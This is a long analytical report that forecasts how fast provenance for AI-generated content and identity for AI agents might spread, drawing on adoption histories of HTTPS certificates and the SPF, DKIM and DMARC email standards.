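# How fast authentication standards spread, and what that implies for AI provenance and agent identity

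## What is being forecast and how adoption is measured

An authentication standard is a published method that lets one party prove where something comes from and another check the proof. Browsers use one to confirm that they have reached a bank's real website, and mailbox providers use others to catch messages with forged sender addresses. AI has added two candidates for authentication. The first is AI-generated text, images, sound and video, which people often cannot tell from human work. They could check using provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and how it changed. The second is the AI agent, an AI system that acts on websites and services on behalf of a person or organisation. Websites often cannot trace an agent's requests to anyone.

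This report forecasts how long it will take before most AI outputs carry provenance that a stranger can check, and before most AI agents carry an identity that a website can check. Designs exist for both, and the best evidence of how fast people will use them comes from older standards for authenticating other things.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Nearly all of these standards use public-key cryptography. The signer, the party that attaches the proof, runs a program that produces two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file, the signer's software condenses it into a short fingerprint and combines that fingerprint with the private key to produce a digital signature, a string of characters that travels with the file. Anyone with the public key can then test the signature against the file. The test succeeds only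 if the matching private key made the signature and nobody has altered the file since. The method depends on nobody being able to compute the private key from the public one.

A signature on its own shows only that the holder of some private key signed, and a forger can also make a key pair and claim that it belongs to a bank. To guard against this, a third party called a certificate authority issues a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, such as example.com. Browsers come with a list of authorities' public keys, so a browser can use one of those keys to check the certificate, then use the key in the certificate to check the website.

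Such vouching can run through several links. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) describes the chain in DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's directory of names. The checking software starts with one key, the directory root's. That key signs the key for .com, which signs the key for example.com, which signs the website's address. If a link is missing, the checking stops there.

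A valid certificate chain shows who signed, but not whether the signer is honest or the content is true. Watermarks, signals hidden in the content itself, can work without certificates, but someone still has to run the detector.

### Four things that go by the name of adoption

A verifier is the party that checks a proof, such as a browser, mailbox provider, operating system or social platform. Some verifiers are also enforcers, meaning that many signers depend on them and they can refuse, flag or demote whatever lacks a valid proof. Enforcers run the same software as other verifiers, but they have power over signers because signers need to reach their users.

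People use the word "adoption" for at least four states of affairs. Take an invented standard for labelling AI-generated images:

1. The standard exists. A committee has published a specification, perhaps with some code.
2. Signers publish proofs. Image generators attach signed labels, whether or not anyone reads them.
3. Verifiers check the proofs. Social platforms test the label on each upload.
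4. Failures have consequences. A platform blocks or demotes an image whose label fails the test.

If 80% of images carry labels, and platforms test 10% of uploads and act on none of the results, then adoption is 80%, 10% or zero, depending on whether it means labeling, testing or enforcement. The figure in a press release will probably be 80%. Publishing and enforcement in particular can be decades apart.

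Thaler and Aboba (2008) use a similar ladder in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical direction. They count a protocol as failed if mainstream products do not implement it, if nobody deploys it (or everyone leaves it switched off), or if nobody uses it. Every new protocol meets all three conditions, so they advise waiting five to ten years before judging one. Authentication needs the extra rung at the top because a check protects nobody unless it changes what happens to forgeries.

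### Counting sites and counting traffic

Even within one of these senses, the share depends on the unit counted. Suppose 1,000 websites serve 100 million page loads a day. Ten giants serve 70 million of them, and the other 990 sites split the rest evenly. If all ten giants and 90 of the small sites adopt a standard, the population share, which weights each site equally, is 10%, while the usage-weighted share, which counts page loads, is about 73%. If instead 500 small sites and no giants adopt it, the population share is 50% and the usage-weighted share is about 15%.

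The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how often an ordinary user meets a proof needs the usage-weighted share. Someone who wants to treat a missing proof as suspicious also needs the population share, since the unsigned remainder may consist of thousands of small, honest sites. Ozment and Schechter's figures for HTTPS, the standard that authenticates websites, show how much the choice of measure can matter. By 2006 HTTPS was common among online merchants and financial institutions, yet the whole web had fewer than 300,000 certificates, against 40 million registered names in .com alone, a ratio of under 1%.

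### Forecasting from a reference class

The natural way to forecast a standard is to study it closely, including who backs it, what the law will require and which parts remain unbuilt. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky called this the internal approach. They recommended an external approach, which treats the case as one of many and bases the forecast on how long such projects usually take. The two are now known as the inside view and the outside view. The term "inside view" appears in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Inside views tend to underestimate how long a project will take, partly because small risks of delay accumulate. A plan with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to go smoothly, has only a 35% chance of going smoothly throughout.

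*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the story of a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. When asked how comparable teams had fared, their curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years, and schools rarely used the result. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of this outside view, a forecast based on comparable projects, a fluke. He claims only that the method gives a ballpark estimate when the comparison class is properly chosen. When forecasting standards, the share of efforts that are abandoned matters as much as the time the others take.

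Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. For British roads, the distribution of cost overruns came from 172 completed projects. A planner who accepts an even chance of overspending adds 15% to the budget, and one who wants an 80% chance of staying within it adds 32%. In 2004 reviewers applied the equivalent figures for rail to a tram line in Edinburgh, which its promoters had estimated would cost about £320 million. The reviewers estimated £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. The method gives a range of outcomes with probabilities, and the forecaster doesn't need to know exactly what will go wrong.

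The hard part is choosing the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher forecasting a novel's sales, who could compare it with the same author's earlier books, which are few but similar, or with all hardback novels, which are many but varied. AI provenance poses the same trade-off. Internet protocols in general make a large class, but most of them don't verify anyone's identity, while schemes for labelling media are too few and too new to provide a distribution. Authentication standards are a middle option. Kahneman and Tversky also suggest changing the quantity being forecast when cases look too different to compare, for instance by using percentage overruns instead of absolute costs. Measuring how many years a standard takes to go from 10% to 90% adoption does something similar, because that figure can be compared across websites, phone calls and photographs.

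Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes with no precedent. Both caveats apply to AI and are a reason for wide forecast ranges, but they give little reason to trust the inside view instead.

### The logistic curve

New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the supply of non-adopters runs down. The usual description is the logistic curve:

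$$p(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the share of adopters at time $t$, $L$ is the ceiling the share approaches, and $k$ sets the speed. The midpoint, $t_0$, is when the share reaches half of $L$ and grows fastest. Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, call the spread of hybrid corn among Iowa farmers a classic case.

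If everyone eventually adopts, $L = 1$. The share is 10% when $e^{-k(t - t_0)} = 9$, which is $\ln 9 / k$ years before the midpoint, and 90% when the same term equals 1/9, which is $\ln 9 / k$ years after it. The 10-to-90 time is therefore $2 \ln 9 / k$, or about $4.39 / k$ years. Levinson (2026) points out in *The ‘b’s’ Knees* that this window is a convention. For the same curve, the time from 15% to 85% would be about a fifth shorter.

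With $L = 1$, the formula can be rewritten as a straight line, $\ln(p / (1 - p)) = k(t - t_0)$, so two measurements determine it. For example, if a standard had 20% adoption in 2020 and 50% in 2023, the left-hand side rose from −1.39 to 0 over three years. That gives $k \approx 0.46$ per year and a 10-to-90 time of about 9.5 years. The curve passes 80% in 2026 and 90% late in 2027.

If the true ceiling is instead 60%, because the remaining signers have no reason to adopt, a curve with $k \approx 0.77$ passes through the same two points but reaches 59% in 2026 and barely rises after that. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which curve is right, a known weakness of the method. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies through patent social network* (2023) reports that estimates of the ceiling are unstable for emerging technologies with a short record. *Integrated assessment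 modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of road transport, adds that the speed can't be determined precisely without data from beyond the midpoint. Both warnings apply to AI provenance and agent identity because they are new, so any estimate of their speed has to rely on older cases.

The ceiling of a growth curve can also change. Marchetti and his co-authors fit England's population with a curve that levels off at 5 million, followed by a second curve that adds 48 million after industrialisation. A curve fitted only to the early centuries would have matched the data closely but missed the later growth. Similarly, an enforcer that begins to demand proofs can raise the ceiling on a standard's adoption.

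### Why standards get stuck

Signing is of little use until someone checks the signatures, which is itself of little use until most honest parties sign. Ozment and Schechter model this dependence. Each user $i$ has a fixed adoption cost $c_i$ and a benefit $b_i(A)$ that depends on the set $A$ of adopters and never shrinks as the set grows. Users adopt one at a time, each waiting until the benefit exceeds the cost. If nobody's benefit exceeds the cost while $A$ is small, nobody starts, even when a whole group would gain by adopting together. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem.

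Authentication has a worse form of this problem. In their example, Bob receives an unsigned email that bears Alice's name. He should reject it if Alice signs all her mail and accept it if she has never signed anything, but he doesn't know which is true. If he accepts all unsigned mail, signatures don't protect him from forgeries. If he rejects it all, he loses mail from every honest person who hasn't started signing.

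In a hypothetical example, Bob's mailbox receives 100 honest messages and 20 forgeries a day, and a forgery that gets through does as much harm as losing two honest messages. Rejecting unsigned mail then prevents as much harm as losing 40 honest messages would do, but it also loses every honest message without a signature. It is therefore worthwhile only if more than 60 of the 100 honest messages are signed. Below that point Bob does better to ignore signatures, and senders who know this have little reason to add them.

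Ozment and Schechter list several ways to get a standard enough users that it spreads on its own. A government or industry body can compel everyone to adopt it, or just enough users to reach that tipping point. Designers can bundle the standard with something people already want, or aim it at single organisations that benefit even if no one else adopts it, which is how SSH, a secure way to log in to remote computers, spread. Groups can also agree to adopt together, and a sponsor can cut the cost. Compelling some users is not always enough. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, but in 2006 the rest of the web had still not followed. Ozment and Schechter also hoped that DNSSEC would help other standards by letting people announce in a signed directory that they sign their mail, but DNSSEC itself stalled, covering only about 6% of the top million domains in June 2022, according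 to the Dutch foundation NLnet.

Thaler and Aboba treat the chicken-and-egg problem of attracting users as a symptom of how a protocol distributes burdens and benefits. Their eight case studies suggest that early success depends mostly on meeting a real need and benefiting early adopters before the rest of the internet supports the protocol. Technical quality mattered little. WEP, an early and badly flawed security scheme for Wi-Fi, spread widely because each network could switch it on alone. Eight cases picked to illustrate an argument are thin evidence, but the diagnosis fits AI provenance well. A company that labels its images takes on the work and expense, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who see them. Agent identity may start from a better position if websites give identified agents access that they deny to others. An enforcer that requires signing changes the incentives in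 both cases, because signing then gives access to the enforcer's users.

HTTPS, email authentication, code signing, two-factor login and passkeys, caller ID authentication and DNSSEC make a workable reference class because each had to get past this obstacle on a network that already ran without it, and because somebody measured its progress. Their enforcers also had different amounts of power, so we can ask whether that power explains how fast each spread. The class deliberately includes slow standards, since a class made up of successes would produce forecasts that are too fast. *When can bundling help adoption of network technologies or services?* (Weber, Guérin and de Oliveira) notes that many potentially valuable network technologies never take off. Some bias probably remains, because standards that failed early left very little data. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*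 (2013) describes finding past cases with valid data as the hardest part of the method.

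## HTTPS: twenty slow years, then five fast ones

HTTPS has one of the longest and best-measured records in the reference class. Netscape, an early web browser company, introduced it in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect card payments and passwords. Twenty years later it covered fewer than half of page loads in Google's Chrome browser, but about five years after that it covered nearly all of them.

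### What HTTPS proves

When a browser opens an https address, it checks the site's certificate, and browser and server then encrypt everything they exchange. A Wi-Fi operator or internet provider in between can't read the page or alter it, and the user knows that the page comes from whoever controls that domain name.

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) stresses that HTTPS protects only against attackers on the network. A fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's address can get a valid certificate for it, and *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2016) found early signs of this.

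### How a site gets a certificate

Until 2015, getting an HTTPS certificate took money, manual work and waiting, as Aas, Barnes and colleagues describe in *Let's Encrypt* (2019). The site's administrator chose a certificate authority and paid it. In 2015 the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate covering a single domain name. The administrator then generated a key pair, put the public key into a formal request, proved control of the domain by hand, waited for the certificate (sometimes for days) and worked out how to install it on the server. The administrator had to repeat the process when the certificate expired, about a year later.

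Aas and his co-authors founded Let's Encrypt, the free authority that automated this routine, so they had reason to make the old way look bad. But an independent test supports their account. In December 2015, Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, gave 28 university students two hours to set up HTTPS on a web server. They chose students who knew about security, 17 of whom had done the job before, and a mock authority issued certificates through a simple web page. Four students still failed to get HTTPS working, and only four earned an A on a standard security rating.

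Let's Encrypt issued its first browser-trusted certificate in September 2015 and opened to the public that December. It uses a protocol called ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment), in which software does all the work:

1. The site's software generates a key pair and registers the public key with Let's Encrypt as its account.
2. It asks for a certificate for, say, example.com.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random token and a choice of tests.
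4. In the most common test, the site's software puts the token in a file at a set address on example.com.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the token is there, whoever made the request controls the site.
6. The software sends the public key that the certificate should vouch for, and Let's Encrypt returns the signed certificate.

Sites can also put the token in their domain's DNS records. Either way, the test verifies control of the domain but nothing about its owner. Certificates are free and last 90 days, which is short enough to push owners to automate renewal. The service is cheap to run because no staff take part in issuing certificates. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind it, spent about $3 million in 2018.

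Let's Encrypt also had to get browsers to trust it. Browsers and phones come with lists of trusted authorities, and a new entry can take years to reach most devices. ISRG avoided the wait by arranging for IdenTrust, an established authority, to sign Let's Encrypt's key with its own, so nearly every browser accepted the certificates from the start.

### Counting the climb

In January 2014, eight years after Ozment and Schechter's count of certificates, HTTPS still carried only about 20% of web traffic on a Japanese network link that Felt and colleagues examined. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS covered 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, and that the share has barely moved since. The ranges mostly reflect differences between operating systems.

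The HTTPS share is lower in Firefox. ISRG (2025) reports that it rose worldwide from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and has stayed there. In the United States it is close to 95%.

Both browsers measure the same web, so the gap needs explaining. Felt and colleagues, who worked at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, compared several measures in February 2017 and got very different answers:

| What they counted, February 2017 | Share with HTTPS |
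|---|---|
| Time spent on pages, Chrome on Windows, US | 76% |
| Page loads, Chrome on Windows, US | 63% |
| Page loads, Chrome on Windows, Japan | 36% |
| 100 most popular sites, HTTPS available | 87% |
| 100 most popular sites, HTTPS by default | 23% |
| Top million sites, HTTPS available | 40% |
| Top million sites, HTTPS by default | 10% |
| All web servers that an internet-wide scan found | 10% |

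Even "page loads" is ambiguous. Facebook often changes a page's content without loading a new page, so an hour on Facebook may count as one page load or dozens, depending on whether these changes are included. Facebook already used HTTPS, and including them raised the HTTPS share of page loads in desktop Chrome by 20 points. The share also depends on browsing habits. Suppose Alice and Bob each run a Google search, which uses HTTPS, and read nine results that don't. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so 10% of her page loads use HTTPS. Bob returns to the Google page after each result, so about 50% of his do.

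The Chrome trend that Felt and colleagues published in 2017 included in-page moves, and the Firefox trend didn't. That difference can't explain much of today's gap. Even if half of all counted events were in-page moves on HTTPS sites, a total of 97% would still imply 94% for ordinary page loads. The browsers' samples also differ. Firefox's figures came from the 0.7% of its users who had opted in to sharing data, whereas Chrome's came from everyone who hadn't opted out. The figures for Japan and the US suggest that country matters too.

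Private sites, such as company intranets, probably account for some of the rest. Thompson, Acer and colleagues found that Chrome's HTTPS share on Linux was 84%, close to Firefox's worldwide figure, but nearly 97% without private sites. ISRG also suspects intranets but says it knows little beyond that. The choice of browser data affects forecasts, since a curve fitted to Firefox's numbers would level off at 80% and one fitted to Chrome's near 100%.

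By August 2017, most page loads used HTTPS, but a smaller share of sites supported it. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) reports a scan that month of the million most popular sites. HTTPS worked on 60% of the top 10,000 but on only 45% of the rest.

Felt and colleagues also used the trends of early 2017 to forecast that desktop browsing would be largely HTTPS within two years, and the top sites almost entirely HTTPS within a year and a half. They expected less popular sites to need five more years unless some tool, hosting service or campaign produced a breakthrough. The desktop forecast held up well, as Chrome's HTTPS share was 72–95% by 2019, depending on the platform. The less popular sites probably beat their forecast. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019, and found that the share without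 HTTPS fell from 44% to 34% by February 2017, and to 14% by January 2019. The pace clearly picked up after the forecast, though this isn't a clean test because sites that stay on such a list for years are more popular than the average site on it.

### What pushed sites to switch

Some large services moved early. Gmail made HTTPS the default in January 2010, and Twitter followed in February 2012. The wider push came after the public learned what was happening to web traffic in transit. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 revealed mass surveillance, and reports in 2014 showed that the phone company Verizon was inserting tracking codes into its customers' traffic. Felt and colleagues credit such revelations with starting the industry's campaign for HTTPS, though the evidence for this is mostly timing. Let's Encrypt can't have started the growth, because HTTPS use in Chrome was already rising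 by July 2014, more than a year before Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate. ISRG's own figures also suggest an earlier start. Its 2019 annual report puts the worldwide share at 39% when the first certificates appeared, well above the "below 30%" that ISRG now gives as the starting point.

In August 2014 Google began to favour HTTPS sites in its search rankings, though it called this a very lightweight signal. The effect was hard to measure from outside Google because the change applied to every site at once, leaving no comparison group. The effect of the US government's order that federal sites adopt HTTPS is easier to measure because the order had a clear target group, but it covered only a small share of the web.

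The evidence on free certificates is much better. They explain much of the growth in the share of sites using HTTPS but, at least directly, little of the growth in the share of connections using it. In January 2019 Let's Encrypt certificates covered 58% of the domain names with live certificates, more than all other authorities combined. Yet they protected under 4% of the new secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Most of those connections went to big sites that bought certificates elsewhere. Free certificates don't seem to have helped big sites by driving prices down either, since the large commercial authorities charged at least as much in 2019 as in 2015.

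Let's Encrypt both brought in new sites and won customers from other authorities. Manousis and colleagues cite a 2016 count by J.C. Jones of Mozilla, who helped build Let's Encrypt, in which 90% of domains with its certificates had never had one that browsers trusted. Among established popular sites that used Let's Encrypt in 2019, however, Aas and colleagues found that 75% had previously used another authority. Manousis and colleagues also report that in early 2016 only 54% of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates were using them.

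Price was probably not the only obstacle. StartCom, another authority, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011 without a comparable effect. Aas and colleagues argue that free certificates and automation depend on each other. An authority can't afford to give away millions of certificates if staff must check each one, and a hosting company can't easily automate a process that requires a payment for every customer.

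Hosting companies could then switch their customers over in bulk. Mirian and colleagues found that 81% of the less popular sites on Cloudflare, which turned HTTPS on automatically and for free, supported it. At GoDaddy, which charged for it on several plans, the figure was 24%. A site's age and server software barely predicted whether it had HTTPS. The comparison shows only a correlation, because owners who care about security may choose Cloudflare. But for many customers the host made the decision, and certificate volumes are consistent with that explanation. About half of all domains with Let's Encrypt certificates got them through cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies install for their customers. ISRG says the website builders Squarespace and Shopify contributed significantly to Let's Encrypt's first day of a million certificates, in September 2018.

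Browser makers, meanwhile, pressured sites to adopt HTTPS. In April 2016 Chrome stopped sharing visitors' locations with sites that lacked it. Chrome and Firefox also allowed service workers, scripts that let a site work offline, only on HTTPS pages. In early 2017 both browsers began warning users about to type passwords or card numbers into HTTP pages. Chrome later labelled all HTTP pages "Not secure".

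It is hard to say how much these measures achieved. Among 100 top sites outside Google, the share that sent visitors to HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% between February 2016 and February 2017. The password warnings had only just begun by then, so they could explain the rise only if sites acted in anticipation. That is possible, because Google had announced its plans in September 2016. Felt and colleagues credit the rise to public demand and the reserved features. They were close to the decisions, but they had no experiment to test this judgment, because browser makers never withheld the labels from a random set of sites. The spread of HTTPS also made the penalties possible, since browser makers could penalise HTTP without annoying everyone only because so many sites had already left it.

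Browsers had been able to check certificates for two decades, so a site that switched to HTTPS got the full benefit at once. All of these pushes relied on that advantage, which new standards usually lack. Aas and colleagues contrast HTTPS with DANE, a 2012 scheme for publishing a site's keys in DNSSEC's signed directory. DANE needed browsers and sites to change together, and it never overcame that bootstrapping problem.

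### The company name that users ignored

HTTPS also included a failed attempt to prove more than control of a domain. For a higher price, a certificate authority would check a company's legal identity and issue an extended-validation certificate. Browsers then displayed the company's name, such as "PayPal, Inc.", next to the address, in the hope that customers would notice if it was missing on a fake site.

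Thompson, Shelton and colleagues tested this in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019). For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from a random 1% of users and kept it for another 1%, with millions of people in each group. The two groups behaved almost identically. Users who saw the name submitted forms on 43.45% of visits to these sites, compared with 43.49% for users who didn't. Time on the page and use of saved card details didn't differ significantly either. The clearest effect was that people clicked on the name when it was there, usually without doing anything afterwards. One of the 20 largest sites lost some visits when the name disappeared, but the effect was small.

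The team also showed over 1,800 people in the US and Britain login pages for PayPal or the bank HSBC, some with the wrong country code beside the company's name. At most 8% of any group remarked on it. When participants explained why they felt comfortable logging in, no more than 4% mentioned the company-name certificate, while up to 35% mentioned the padlock or another sign of HTTPS. One limitation of the field experiment is that it removed the name from genuine sites. On a fake site with an odd-looking address, a missing name might still prompt a second look.

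Browser makers found the evidence sufficient, and by late 2019 Chrome, Firefox and Safari had dropped the special display or were about to. Over 83% of the 100 most popular sites were then still using certificates that involved some check of the organisation's identity. Software checked this proof of identity correctly, but almost no visitors used it, even though the sites had paid for it.

Thompson, Shelton and colleagues recommended warnings that interrupt users when something is wrong, instead of badges that reassure them. Warnings don't always work either. An older study cited by Krombholz and colleagues found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings, though a later redesign led more of them to turn back.

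### The last few percent

Much of the HTTP that remains is hard to remove. The largest part is traffic to private sites, such as a home router's settings page at 192.168.0.1. Millions of routers use the same address, so no authority can certify that it belongs to anyone in particular. Excluding private sites, Chrome's HTTPS share in 2025 was over 99% on Android and Mac and 98% on Windows.

Another part comes from the many links that still point to an HTTP address, which then redirects to HTTPS. The visitor sees only a secure page, but an attacker on the network can intercept the first request and send the visitor somewhere else. Often nobody has fixed the link, though Thompson, Acer and colleagues say that many of the organisations responsible could easily do so.

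In October 2026 Chrome began asking users for permission before connecting to a public site over HTTP. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the "Not secure" label wasn't enough: users may overlook it, it never appears during a redirect, and it appears only after the connection has already exposed them. The plateau in HTTPS adoption also showed that the remaining HTTP wouldn't disappear on its own.

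Google offered the prompt as an option in 2022, tested it on a small share of users in 2025, and turned it on in early 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen stronger protection. In the 2025 test, the median user saw the prompt less than once a week, and 95% of users saw it fewer than three times a week. Chrome doesn't repeat the prompt for sites a user visits regularly, and it doesn't show it for private sites. Users can also click through the prompt or turn it off.

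Like Bob with his unsigned email, Chrome could reasonably treat a missing proof as suspicious only once nearly all honest sites had one. Even then, the default warning came about six years after the plateau began, and it still doesn't block anything.

### A forced change in 102 days

Chrome can move much faster when sites already have certificates and only need different ones. On 3 December 2026, Google's security team announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a common type of signature key. Google describes this as part of an accelerated move towards cryptography that can withstand quantum computers.

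A site is affected if any authority in its certificate chain signs with such a key. Its owner has 102 days to get a new certificate from an authority with a different kind of key, or visitors will see a full-page warning. Google says it has contacted all the authorities that use the affected keys.

Automation makes such a deadline more realistic than it would have been in 2015. A site that renews every 90 days will replace its certificate at least once before March, so if its certificate authority has switched to an acceptable key by then, the owner does not have to do anything. Owners who still install certificates by hand must find out about the deadline, check their chain and arrange a replacement themselves.

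## Email: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

The protocol that carries email dates from the 1980s and lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. Three later standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let the owner of a domain such as bank.example prove which mail comes from it and tell mailbox providers what to do with the rest. By 2025 more than half of the most popular domains had a DMARC policy, but only about a quarter had one strict enough to keep forgeries out of the inbox.

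### One forged message, three checks

Suppose a fraudster, Mallory, writes to Alice and puts support@bank.example in the From line. Every email also has an envelope address, which the two mail servers use between themselves and Alice rarely sees. Mallory owns the domain evil.example and uses it on the envelope. Alice's mailbox provider then runs three checks:

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) relies on a list, which each domain's owner publishes in DNS, of the servers that may send its mail. The provider looks up the list for the envelope's domain, evil.example, and finds Mallory's server on it. The message passes.
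2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) relies on a digital signature, which the sending server adds to the message along with the name of the signing domain. The provider fetches that domain's public key from DNS and tests the signature. Mallory has signed as evil.example, so the message passes again.
3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) compares the domain in the From line with the domains that passed the other checks. At least one of them must match, or "align". Since evil.example doesn't match bank.example, the message fails.

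The provider now looks up the bank's published policy at _dmarc.bank.example. Under "none", the bank states no preference, and the provider treats the message as it otherwise would. Under "quarantine", the bank calls such mail suspicious, and the provider usually puts it in the spam folder. Under "reject", the bank declares such mail unauthorized, and the provider can refuse it before delivery. The bank can also ask for regular reports on who sends mail in its name and whether that mail passes.

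A domain owner who publishes a reject policy is announcing that all of the domain's legitimate mail carries a proof. With that information, which Bob lacked, a provider no longer has to guess what a missing proof means.

As with HTTPS, the protection covers only the exact domain. Mallory can still use a lookalike such as bannk.example, or use the bank's name as the display name on her own address. The current specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), treats both as out of scope.

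### Why owners are afraid of reject

Some legitimate messages also fail the checks. Herr and Levine give the example of a bank customer whose old university address forwards everything to their real mailbox. The bank's messages then arrive from the university's server, which isn't on the bank's SPF list. The DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, so the specification requires any domain with a reject policy to sign its mail.

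Mailing lists do more damage because their software often adds a footer or a subject-line tag, which invalidates the DKIM signature. Any SPF pass is for the list's domain, which doesn't match the author's. If Carol's employer publishes a reject policy and Carol posts to a list with 500 subscribers, providers that follow the policy will refuse their users' copies. The list software may then treat those working addresses as dead and unsubscribe them.

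List operators now get around this by replacing the author's address in the From line, usually with one of the list's own. Engineers have worked on better remedies for a decade, but none is in wide use. The best known is ARC, which lets a forwarding server record the results of the checks it made before changing the message.

A reject policy can also block an owner's legitimate mail along with forgeries, because a payroll firm, a newsletter service or a forgotten server may send messages in the company's name that fail the checks. Herr and Levine therefore advise owners to start at none, read the reports, and fix whatever fails before tightening the policy. This can take many months.

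A reject policy may never be right for some domains. Herr and Levine advise against it wherever ordinary users might post to mailing lists. They also forbid mailbox providers to refuse a message solely because of a reject policy, but concede that few providers make allowances for forwarded mail and that their advice is unlikely to change this. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) reports that 84% of .edu domains publish DMARC but only 761 of 4,332 (18%) are at reject. The company, which sells DMARC monitoring, attributes the low share at reject to alumni forwarding. The share of all domains at reject will therefore probably stay well below 100%.

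### Twenty years of publishing

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most internet standards, issued SPF in 2006 and DKIM in 2007. A group of large mail companies released DMARC in 2012. The IETF published DMARC as an informational document, RFC 7489, in 2015 and put it on the standards track in May 2026 as RFC 9989, edited by Herr and Levine.

SPF is the simplest of the three and needs only one DNS entry, yet it spread slowly. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) lists four earlier scans of the million most popular sites, which found SPF on 37% to 54% of domains. Measurements made before 2019 found DMARC on under 5%.

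The most detailed record of its progress since then is *From Matrix to Metrics*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology paper by Länge, Ballreich and colleagues for the MADWeb workshop at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They scanned the 100,000 most popular domains every day from April to December 2025 and graded each DMARC record by how it would affect forged mail and whether the domain owner would receive reports.

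The grading accounts for some weaknesses that simpler counts miss. An owner can publish a policy of reject for bank.example but a policy of none for its subdomains, which lets Mallory write from an invented address such as support@help.bank.example. Under the 2015 version of the standard, an owner could also apply a policy to only a percentage of failing mail, and Mallory could get around a 50% setting by sending more messages. The strictest useful setting therefore applies reject to every failing message from the domain and all its subdomains, and includes an address for reports.

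Over the eight months, the share of domains with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%, and the share with the strictest useful setting rose from 13.1% to 14.8%. At the start, 28% of the domains had a valid record that did nothing against forgeries, and 26% had a policy that would consistently send forgeries to spam or refuse them. Growth was linear, with no jump that might suggest a campaign or a deadline. If the strictest setting kept gaining 1.7 points every eight months, it would reach half of these domains in about 2039.

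The setting never changed at 89.3% of the domains, and it changed once at another 7.5%. Among the 4,069 domains that started without a valid record and later published one, 63% began with a setting that had no effect on forgeries. About half of those didn't ask for reports either, so their records did little except satisfy the large mailbox providers, which by then required bulk senders to have one.

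In April 2025, 19,625 domains had a DMARC policy of "none" with reporting turned on, which Länge and colleagues recommend as a starting point. By December, 968 of them had reached the strictest useful setting and another 1,257 were asking receivers to send all forgeries to spam, only about 11% in total.

In 344 cases, the owner of a domain without DMARC published a quarantine or reject policy with reports and then dropped it. Länge and colleagues suspect that too much legitimate mail had failed the checks, but they couldn't confirm this from their scans. They also counted a domain that didn't answer as having no record, so a few of these cases may have been outages. About 1% of the records were invalid, some because of typing mistakes such as "non" or "quarantinei".

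### Why the totals differ

Companies that sell DMARC services publish their own counts, and they have an interest in showing that many domains still need help. Palisade scanned 99,300 top domains on 14 August 2026, and its chief executive describes the results in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (Chenard, 2026). EasyDMARC (2026) covered 1.8 million domains, and DMARCguard covered 5.5 million.

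| Who counted, and when | Domains | Any DMARC record | Quarantine or reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | 100,000 | 55.6% | 26% |
| Chenard, August 2026 | 99,300 | 58.1% | 37% |
| EasyDMARC, early 2026 | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 23% |
| DMARCguard, February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 12.8% |

Most of the variation in the third column comes from how far down the domain ranking each survey goes. DMARCguard found DMARC on 62.5% of the top 10,000 domains, about twice its figure for the whole list. If EasyDMARC's 1.8 million domains are roughly the top of DMARCguard's list, only about 20% of the remaining 3.7 million have DMARC. A report could accurately put adoption in 2026 at 30% or 60%, depending on which domains it counts.

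Palisade found much more enforcement than the Karlsruhe team on a list of the same size, so depth can't explain the gap. Palisade's scan came 16 months later, and owners may have tightened their policies in the meantime. The Karlsruhe team also graded more harshly, treating a domain with an open subdomain policy as unprotected. The share of domains with a record was nearly the same in the Karlsruhe scan of December 2025 and Palisade's scan the following August, but this is only weak evidence that growth has stopped, because the lists aren't identical.

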